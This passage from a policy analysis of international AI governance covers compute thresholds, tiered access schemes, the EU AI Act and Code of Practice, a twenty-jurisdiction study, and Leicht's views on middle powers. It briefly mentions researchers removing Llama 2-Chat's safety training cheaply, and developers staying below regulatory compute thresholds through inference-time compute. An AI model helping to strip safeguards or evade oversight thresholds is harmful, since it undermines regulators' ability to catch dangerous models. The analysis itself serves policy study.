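These schemes all use training compute to identify the models that need attention, which is practical because developers can estimate it before a run begins. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. By then someone may already have stolen the weights, so security rules need a measure that is available earlier.

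The number of models a threshold covers depends heavily on its exponent, because each increase of one means ten times as much computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total computation available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The paper's median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets, are for all models released by the end of each year.

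| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Stauffacher's range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ is meant to cover only the very top of the frontier. On these forecasts, the upper figure would do that at the end of 2026, but the lower one would cover about twelve times as many models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 existing models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast, but both use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement only mildly confirms either one.

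Many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. Regulators may get better figures from the developers, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU's regime nor the 2023 American one established an independent technical way to check them.

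A regulator could keep the number of models covered steady by tying the threshold to the largest model so far, much as a bank's score depends on its share of the total. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. However, a model could fall below the threshold because someone else trained a larger one, without becoming any safer.

Gains in efficiency create the opposite problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require less than 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate. A threshold aimed at a particular danger therefore has to fall over time, while one meant to cover only a handful of the largest models has to rise, as Belfield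 intends, so one threshold can't serve both purposes for long. *The Closing Window* notes that compute thresholds would probably stop working altogether if a dangerous model ever needed only one consumer graphics chip.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports several methods, including further training a smaller existing model and using a lot of computation when the model answers. It finds that existing thresholds count only computation used in training, so the computation used in the second method does not count toward them.

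Compute can still be useful as a first filter despite these weaknesses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to provide a way to change both the metric and the threshold value. This would be harder in an international treaty than in a single legislature, because every change might need the consent of states that had already negotiated the old value. Giving the review to an expert panel, as Stauffacher proposes, would help only if states agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

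### What capability tests add

Tests can measure a dangerous ability more directly than compute can. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes using both to decide who may use a model. Systems for learning would be open to everyone. More capable systems for research and development would come with conditions such as registration. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, whose weights would stay private.

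Compute sets only a minimum tier in this scheme. The main evidence for the top tier comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model helps with biological or cyber attacks. The system's autonomy and field of use also count, and the system is placed in the highest tier that any criterion indicates. Stauffacher's treaty includes a model in the core only if it has both high compute and high capability, so a test can only take a large model out. In Toh and Jain's scheme, a test can also put a small model into the top tier, which makes the scheme much less vulnerable to gains in efficiency.

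This approach requires someone to test many more models, and to do it in time, which the British and American institutes only partly managed with Kimi K3. A test can also miss an ability that a determined user later brings out. The result applies only to the version tested. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computation. Toh and Jain would therefore check whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

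Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers using criteria from an international standards body. The tier depends on a system's field of use as well as its development. A system offered for teaching could be in the lowest tier, while one offered for running a power grid would be in the highest.

### One model under four schemes

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used the same amount, but with current methods the new model would be far more capable. Tests show that it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. An electricity company in Kenya wants to use it to run part of the national grid.

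| Scheme | Where the model falls | What the developer must do | Who sets the rules for the Kenyan grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher | Below the binding core | Nothing binding under the treaty | Kenya |
| Trager and colleagues | Above the example line of 10²⁴ | Obtain licences and use a licensed data centre | Kenya, within international minimum standards |
| Belfield | Below 10²⁶ | Have the model tested before release | Presumably Kenya |
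| Toh and Jain | Top tier, because of the tests and the use | Keep the weights private and limit access to vetted users | A national body, using international criteria |

Some treaty proposals are much stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set thresholds. Two would ban training this model, and the other two would require a licence or monitoring. Across the four, the threshold for an outright ban ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

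Stauffacher's scheme handles this model worst, because the treaty does not cover a danger that the tests have already found. Belfield's scheme would probably detect the danger before release, but the international standards would not have required the developer to guard the weights during training. Trager and colleagues' licence would apply early enough, but it would also apply to many harmless models. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 19 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023, and the licensing paper itself says the figure would need adjusting. Toh and Jain's proposal gives the most sensible result on release, but only if somebody tests the model first. A low compute threshold that triggered security and testing requirements, with the terms of release depending on the test results, would handle this case better than any of the four proposals as written.

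If the company then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds Belfield's threshold and the lower end of Stauffacher's range. If it instead uses the same computation to let the model reason for longer before answering, the model may improve just as much, but its classification under all these compute thresholds stays the same.

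## Reaching foreign developers through national law and shared standards

Most of the tiered schemes depend on a treaty or an international organisation that does not exist yet. Hacker and colleagues instead start with what deployer states can do now, through national law at home and shared technical standards abroad. Their main example is the EU, which they treat as a group of deployer states acting together. The EU already imposes legal duties on developers wherever they are based.

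### Local deployers and foreign developers

Hacker and colleagues compare AI with data protection, where regulators for a long time did little to enforce the EU's law, the GDPR, against the largest technology companies. The legal scholar Filippo Lancieri attributes such failures to the companies' market power and to how much more they know than their regulators. Hacker and colleagues expect both problems to be milder among deployers, because adapting an existing model resembles ordinary software development and many firms can afford it. A regulator of many medium-sized firms also has less trouble hiring technical staff and loses fewer of them to the companies it oversees.

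They expect competitors to help with enforcement. A company that pays to test its voice assistant in Indonesian has good reason to complain about or sue a rival that skips the tests. Deployers also benefit from regulation of the developers that supply their models, because they get better-tested models and can share the liability if something goes wrong.

All this requires a competitive market, so Hacker and colleagues want states to concentrate first on preventing a few firms from dominating it. The approach also requires a local deployer. When a student in Nairobi opens ChatGPT, the American developer runs the product itself, so Kenya has to deal with a large foreign company. The argument therefore applies much better to GoTo's assistant than to the chat applications that developers offer directly to the public. A formal model addresses the separate question of whether rules on deployers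 improve safety even where they are enforceable (see "Whether rules on deployers alone make products safer").

Budgets for national enforcement varied a lot in 2024. Hacker and colleagues report that the EU planned to spend €46.5 million on its new AI Office, while the UK alone had earmarked €116 million for its AI safety institute. They also want states to revise older laws that hinder compliance. For example, a company cannot easily check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently if data protection law stops it from recording anyone's ethnicity. Free public testing tools would make compliance cheaper for small firms.

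Deployers cannot remove every risk in a model, so Hacker and colleagues also look for a way to influence developers. They think only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their laws abroad. Other states would do better to form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each national standards body usually has one vote there, and the discussions are technical, so a small state may achieve more there than by passing a law it cannot enforce.

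A standard matters most when a law refers to it. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company has met a legal duty if it follows the official European standard for that duty. The third part of Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's series, *Global AI Governance*, suggests that other states could adopt a similar rule and accept American, European or international standards as a shared minimum. Even so, they think effective regulation of the big developers will probably remain a privilege of a few powerful countries.

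A vote is also worth less to a state that cannot send engineers to the meetings where members draft the text, while large developers can easily pay to send theirs. But standards still give a small state one practical advantage, because it can enforce them against its own buyers. Kenya could require its hospitals to use only models tested to an agreed standard. An American company that wanted those customers would have to produce the test results. If the developer of an open-weight model sells nothing in Kenya, the hospital or its supplier could commission the tests. One country's hospitals are too small a market to change how a company builds its models, so the approach depends on many states requiring the same tests.

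### The EU's duties on model developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, meaning it learns from the data without human labels. The model must also be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other companies must be able to build it into their own products. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, so it covers both hosted models and open weights.

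The Act calls these companies providers. Every provider must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the think tank interface, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the transparency measures unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues write that, to qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model freely. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because Moonshot's licence requires large commercial hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

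Providers of models with systemic risk have a second set of duties. They must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

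Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that South Korea's rules, by contrast, apply only to a model that meets three criteria at once: training above 10²⁶ FLOP, capability at the state of the art, and a severe potential impact. The American model described earlier, which used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could help a novice make a biological weapon, would be in the EU's upper tier from the start. It would be below Korea's compute threshold, so Korea's rules would not apply to it whatever testing had found.

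The EU's rule handles this case better and can correct mistakes in both directions, but its drawback is that it covers many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2026, about three times as many models will have passed the EU's threshold as Korea's. Many of them will be well behind the frontier, and their providers will have to argue for an exemption or do the extra work.

### The Code of Practice

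The Act specifies what providers must achieve but leaves the method fairly open. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, with contributions from almost a thousand companies, academics and other groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. As Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains, a company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

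The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework that defines, in measurable terms, how much risk it will accept. For each new model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It develops scenarios of how each could happen, tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, and compares the results with the limits in its framework.

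If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before going further. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), suitable measures include filtering and cleaning the training data, and the signatory's final decision covers both whether to continue development and whether to sell the model. This rule governs development, and it comes from a region that hosts no company in the frontier group. The signatory reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission.

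CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter still lets each company choose the level of risk it considers acceptable, although the company must choose in advance and cannot quietly adjust the limit before a launch. Independent evaluators must test the model unless the company shows that the model is similarly safe to another that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

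By January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The Code's most specific commitments therefore covered most leading American developers but none of these three Chinese ones.

The Code also has less legal force than the standards Hacker and colleagues had in mind. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as a product safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the official European standards referred to in Article 40. Schwab and colleagues note that providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, adds that the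 standards now being prepared mainly cover high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The route Hacker and colleagues recommend is therefore still untested on the developers it was meant to influence.

### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, it can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, recall them, and require providers to reduce risks. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

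The EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act originally let the Commission give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU, which could have extended the Code beyond its signatories. Schwab and colleagues report that the Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". Some providers now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, with the same deadlines. The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption was still in place when the study's data collection ended on 30 July 2026.

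The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in September that many of the questions that matter most to providers were still unclear. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research programme, fears that providers will end up leading the implementation of the Code themselves.

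The Commission's power over a model depends on how the model is released. If the Commission finds a hosted model too dangerous, it can order the provider to stop offering the model in the EU, but the provider can keep selling it elsewhere. If the weights are open, an order can't recall the copies that Europeans have already downloaded. The Commission has its best chance to influence an open-weight model before release, while a developer that wants European customers is still deciding how to build and test it.

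### Whether EU rules change models elsewhere

A developer could respond to EU rules by changing its models for everyone if that is cheaper than running separate versions. This is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. In the other form, foreign governments copy the rules into their own law.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast both forms for parts of the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They thought large American firms with high-risk systems were especially likely to comply voluntarily outside the EU. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect*, the Center for AI Policy also expects most American firms to comply everywhere, because running two compliance processes, and perhaps training two models, would usually cost more. It expects large companies to stay in the EU market but thinks some smaller ones may leave.

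Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's April 2026 argument against the comparison with earlier EU laws. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems in which they stored and processed personal data, and it then made little sense to maintain a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum that their own law requires. The second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

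Iradukunda had reached the opposite conclusion about the Code in October 2025. On this view, the Code's safety measures apply throughout to the model itself, not to the products built around it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

They disagree less than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, and thinks the rules could influence how those models are developed if the EU specifies them early enough. Whether a measure spreads beyond the EU depends on the cost of confining it there. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model to refuse certain requests would lose a developer $10 million in business outside the EU. The developer will use the safer version everywhere if training and testing a separate version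 for other markets would cost $30 million, but will confine the change to the EU if it would cost $1 million.

The same test gives different answers for different safety measures:

| Measure | What it takes to confine it to the EU | Likely to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | A second training run | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | A second round of post-training and testing | Usually |
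| Filtering the requests and answers of a hosted model | A setting based on the user's location | Only if the developer wants it to |
| Writing risk reports for the regulator | Nothing, since the company can file them in the EU alone | Only if other regulators ask for them |

Iradukunda's claim is too broad, since the Code accepts filters around a model as well as changes to its weights. But Christoph's point about paperwork does not apply to data filtering, which is one of the few measures that also protect an open-weight model after release. It is harder for users to teach a model knowledge it never had than to train away its refusals.

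Even a measure that a company cannot confine to Europe has no effect if the company would have adopted it anyway. Signatories to the Code choose their own risk limits, so a developer with existing safeguards may be able to sign without changing anything. The best evidence for Iradukunda's view would be a case in which a developer altered a model because of the Code and then released the same weights everywhere. CSET explains that signatories must complete the risk process before they release a model in the EU, so a company that launches at home first could expose users outside the EU to the model before the process is finished.

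Paperwork could still multiply, because without a common format for safety evaluations, each regulator would design its own template, and a developer might have to prepare five different packages. Christoph described this problem in February and wanted the AI Office to require a standard summary of every evaluation. The summary would identify the version tested and describe how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to bring out dangerous abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own requirements without repeating it.

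This is close to the coalition that Hacker and colleagues recommend, and it partly answers Christoph's later argument, because companies can limit their documents to Europe only as long as other governments don't ask for them. If ten governments accept the same report, it becomes cheaper for each to demand and for the developer to provide. Christoph expects this to appeal mostly to countries that import AI, since those that hope to build their own industry may prefer their own tests even at a higher cost. The report would also mainly provide information. A regulator in Nairobi would learn more about an American model, but the model would not be safer unless someone acted on the report.

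Delay makes a common format harder to achieve. Christoph warned in April that companies facing unclear guidance build their own temporary compliance systems, which become expensive to merge later. According to Slaughter and May, providers were still in roughly that position in September.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* points to Peru, which has two AI laws similar to the EU's, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting comparable frameworks. Governments that do borrow from the Act mostly take its rules on high-risk systems. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in their study had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government proposed a text close to the EU's, but companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, according to an expert the study consulted. *Brussels effect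 or experimentalism* argues that "experimentalist" governance, in which jurisdictions try out rules and learn from one another, describes the Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. That kind of influence would be weaker, and it would depend on other governments liking what they saw.

### What nineteen states and the EU have adopted

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what governments without a frontier developer have done. They studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official legal databases and ministry and regulator websites, using the same search terms for each.

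A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such models. Loss of human control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. Draft laws, guidance and national strategies were eligible alongside laws in force, and 101 documents met the criteria.

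The researchers then went through each document section by section. For each relevant section, they recorded its legal force, who had to act, at what stage, and what happened if they did not. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, where a full search of a jurisdiction had found nothing. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked every record against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

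The study covers four areas:

| Area | What counted | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole sector or to society | 46% of provisions gave the task to a public authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to measure what a model does or to check claims about it | 136 provisions, six of them binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban, or a duty to watch for breaches or serious incidents | 183 provisions, of which 127 were prohibitions |
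| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, three with both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. This is a generous count because it includes Chile, whose provisions are all in a bill that has not passed, and Germany, which reaches three only through EU law. Kenya has provisions in all four areas, but none of them are binding law.

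Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) were binding, and more than half of those were from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). The UK's 12 binding provisions are all in two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Most governments have used powers they already had over platforms, banks or public bodies. This is roughly what Hacker and colleagues would predict, since these are the organisations that a deployer state can easily reach.

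The prohibitions follow the same pattern. Ninety ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful result. They usually concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where governments often had an existing law to extend. Only about a fifth of the bans on capabilities are binding, compared with about half of the bans on uses, and ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates.

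A regulator can test a model's capabilities before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies, and 56% do not mention how anyone would detect a breach.

Developers have very few binding duties outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no other jurisdiction legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as reaching the companies that build models. Depending on whether Korea's law counts, eighteen or nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions have no such law of their own. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would create one, but none has passed.

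Incident reporting duties are even more concentrated, as no company outside the EU's system has a binding duty to report serious incidents involving its own general-purpose model. Korea's reporting provision, for example, is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. If a fault in one model harmed customers in several countries, no authority in the study would be responsible for combining the reports.

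These figures measure written rules, which can differ a lot from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring central bank guidance that is not formally law. Chilean companies at first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, but chatbots on their websites now identify themselves as AI. The 22% figure therefore probably understates how much pressure companies feel. The number of provisions is also a poor guide to how strict a law is. The researchers made one record for each section, so a law that spreads its duties over ten sections counts for more than an equally strict law with two.

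The choice of jurisdictions and definitions affects the results too. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. They left out the United States and China, so the study cannot show whether hosting developers makes a state stricter or more lenient. They based the four areas partly on the EU's own Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers them best.

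The study also excludes court decisions, military rules and laws that do not deal specifically with general-purpose AI. It would therefore omit an ordinary consumer law that made a company refund customers for its chatbot's mistakes, which is the kind of law Hacker and colleagues expect deployer states to rely on. This makes the counts weak evidence of how well states control their deployers, and better evidence of direct duties on developers. Several deployer states have drafted such duties, but almost none besides the EU has a binding one in force. Anton Leicht, who thinks these states should concentrate on deployment, would see this as sensible (see "The case for regulating deployment and leaving development to the states that host it").

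Eleven of the jurisdictions nevertheless have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to submit or that it can access in other ways, as with Kimi K3, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. Schwab and colleagues argue that states could close this gap by attaching legal consequences to tests they already run, without first agreeing internationally on which capabilities to ban. A large market such as Britain could probably do this, at least with developers that want British customers.

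Iradukunda suggests that smaller states rely on the EU's powers. A country could keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. The Office could use the reports to question the provider, test the model or restrict it in Europe. Kenya, which has committed to a reporting channel but has not set one up, could then help trigger an investigation that it could not carry out alone. Iradukunda accepts that the partner with more resources would tend to set the agenda, so an incident that mattered greatly in Kenya might still be a low priority for the AI Office.

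## The case for regulating deployment and leaving development to the states that host it

Iradukunda's plan for Kenya works only if the EU can make an American developer change a model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts it can. He thinks states without frontier developers should stop trying to control how others build AI and focus on how they use it themselves. He writes mainly about middle powers with capable institutions and industries, such as Germany or Canada, so his advice fits the poorest deployer states less well.

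### Why Leicht expects no preventive treaty

In his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht accepts much of the case for common rules. He agrees that countries acting alone are unlikely to deal with large effects on outsiders, destabilising races or the misuse of open models. But he thinks the political conditions do not exist for what he calls *a priori* governance, meaning agreements made before very powerful systems arrive.

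Most agreements would be pointless without the United States, but it wants little from other countries on AI and could pass stricter rules at home if Americans wanted them. China could not lead instead, because countries that followed it would risk losing American chips and models. Verification would also be risky for both powers, because outsiders might need to see the weights or training methods that each is guarding from the other. Leicht thinks middle powers are badly placed to push either of them, because their governments "care less and know less about AI".

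As evidence for that last point, Leicht cites an American plan to sort countries into three tiers and give only the first unlimited access to the best chips. He would have expected India and the EU to fight hard over their classification. They did little, and he concludes that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

A treaty also takes years to negotiate, and a government's view of AI may change several times in that period. Diplomats who had agreed a deal on deepfakes and copyright would have to reopen it once their ministers began to worry about jobs or weapons. Something similar happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a minor subject and nearly failed once national leaders took an interest.

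Leicht therefore expects *a posteriori* governance, narrow deals that leaders make in a hurry after something goes wrong, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came only when Britain could no longer afford to compete, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals that a crisis summit could adopt overnight. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, similarly concludes that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis.

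The Iran agreement is a poor argument for waiting, though, because it relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. If governments had waited until 2015 to create an inspectorate, they would have had no inspectors to check Iran's compliance. So even if binding rules on AI come only after a shock, there is a good case for building the testing bodies and inspection methods first. Governments also cannot recall open weights by making a deal after a disaster. Leicht himself warns that crisis diplomacy can go badly wrong, as he thinks it did at Versailles in 1919, and notes that the Iran agreement did not last.

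A crisis may prompt countries to cooperate even without a disaster. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, gave middle powers a rare chance to act together. They could start from an existing network for sharing information on AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. The great powers have not taken the opportunity so far. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) reports that their presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on nothing significant.

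### Laws made outside the United States

Leicht turned to national laws in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026). He thinks the Brussels effect turns the AI Act's conditions for entering the European market into rules on development, which is his answer to the expected objection that the Act regulates only market entry.

Leicht thinks those rules will fail once they become expensive. He regards the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice as a good way to implement the Act, but expects that a developer who found a requirement too burdensome would ask the US government for help. European governments would then have to worry about retaliation in other areas. He thinks such rules work best when officials can settle them before politicians and the public are paying attention, as they did with the GDPR. In his view, that is no longer possible with AI, and other countries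 can no longer govern the US from abroad as effectively as they once did.

He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of safety rules can now dismiss them as "European-style", and a middle power that presses for safer models uses up scarce bargaining power for a benefit that goes mostly to other countries. This is the developer state's problem in reverse, since each deployer state would rather leave the work of pressing foreign developers to another. The usual remedy is a coalition that shares the burden, and the EU is already one.

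Leicht's prediction about enforcement is hard to test while the Commission's powers are so new. He also doubts that the European rules add much to SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and this is easier to check. On paper, the European rules add outside evaluation in most cases, the power to take a model off the market, and fines that grow with a company's turnover. California's law has none of these. The difference would be small in practice only if the EU never dared to use its powers, so this claim depends on his prediction about enforcement.

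### Governing and speeding up use

Leicht set out the alternative in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation written with Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can still compete to "favourably adapt frontier artificial intelligence into their governments and economies". These countries would need to secure access to foreign models, reform their public services and find a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace. They would also have to support citizens as income moves from wages to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. Leicht and Ball warn middle powers against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

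In his January essay, Leicht connects this to safety. He thinks misuse may hit middle powers early, because their people are rich enough to attract criminals and their governments are slow to prepare. A government that cannot regulate the models would have to pay for defences, and other countries could use those defences too. The economic danger is also greater in a middle power. Washington can tax an American AI company and support the workers it displaces, but a European government may be unable to tax the profits.

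Little of this is regulation in the ordinary sense. Leicht writes much more about buying and using AI than about what the law should require of a bank or hospital that deploys it. On those legal requirements, the view depends on arguments like those Wang and colleagues make for regulating particular uses.

It also depends on a reliable supply. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), describes what can go wrong for an importer and how to prepare:

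- If a supplier raises its prices, the country needs to be able to switch to another.
- If a supplier diverts scarce computing power elsewhere, the country needs access to data centres in several places.
- If a foreign government cuts off access altogether, the country needs secure data centres for its most sensitive work, and a weaker model from a close ally to fall back on.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht suggested how a country might secure access to AI models. The country would arrange for a data centre of about a gigawatt to be built within two years or so, and the developer using it would promise that any model it sold in the US would also be available in that country. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the country's behalf. Leicht called the idea "somewhat hypothetical". The promise would also not help if the US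 government took a model away from everyone, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 that month (see "How one state's release decisions affect other states").

### A joint frontier model

The Fable 5 shutdown led Leicht to work out what real independence would cost. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he describes a coalition that would build its own frontier model. It would probably start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later if they lost faith in the United States. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

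More than half of that, $275–300 billion, would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $80 billion would go towards keeping the support of voters and industries, for example through cheaper electricity, and $65 billion towards staff. With the costs of buying existing companies, renting computers, expanding energy supply and paying for foreign AI agents, the items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht says his chip and data-centre figures could be far off but are probably the right order of magnitude.

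Getting chips might be harder than finding the money. They would come from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government could stop the project with an export ban. The coalition would have to threaten its own ban on exporting the European machines that chipmakers need. Leicht calls this "a highly risky bet", because it would use up bargaining power that the members could have used to secure access to American models.

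Earlier proposals were similar, including *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is sceptical that any coalition could keep up, because five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht's project would cost an average of $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of that. He considers such comparisons misleading, because the American companies also have to serve billions of customers. The Brookings paper recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated deployments, where security and legal control matter more than price.

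Leicht does not expect governments to take up his plan either. He writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen," and still regards access deals as the best option. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj admired the essay but feared it could become a case for doing nothing.

The proposal also exposes a weakness in the rest of Leicht's view. He says that if the best models matter enormously and the United States is unreliable, a country that wanted certainty would need its own frontier model. In those conditions, a state could govern deployment very well and still lose access to the models its hospitals and ministries run on. Even a successful joint project would give its members control only over their own model, and American and Chinese models could do them as much harm as before.

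### What American states already require of developers

Leaving development to the countries that host it is easier to defend if those countries regulate it anyway. In the United States, individual states acted first. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

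Both laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, the company must publish a transparency report. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the California report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in timing, penalties and reach.

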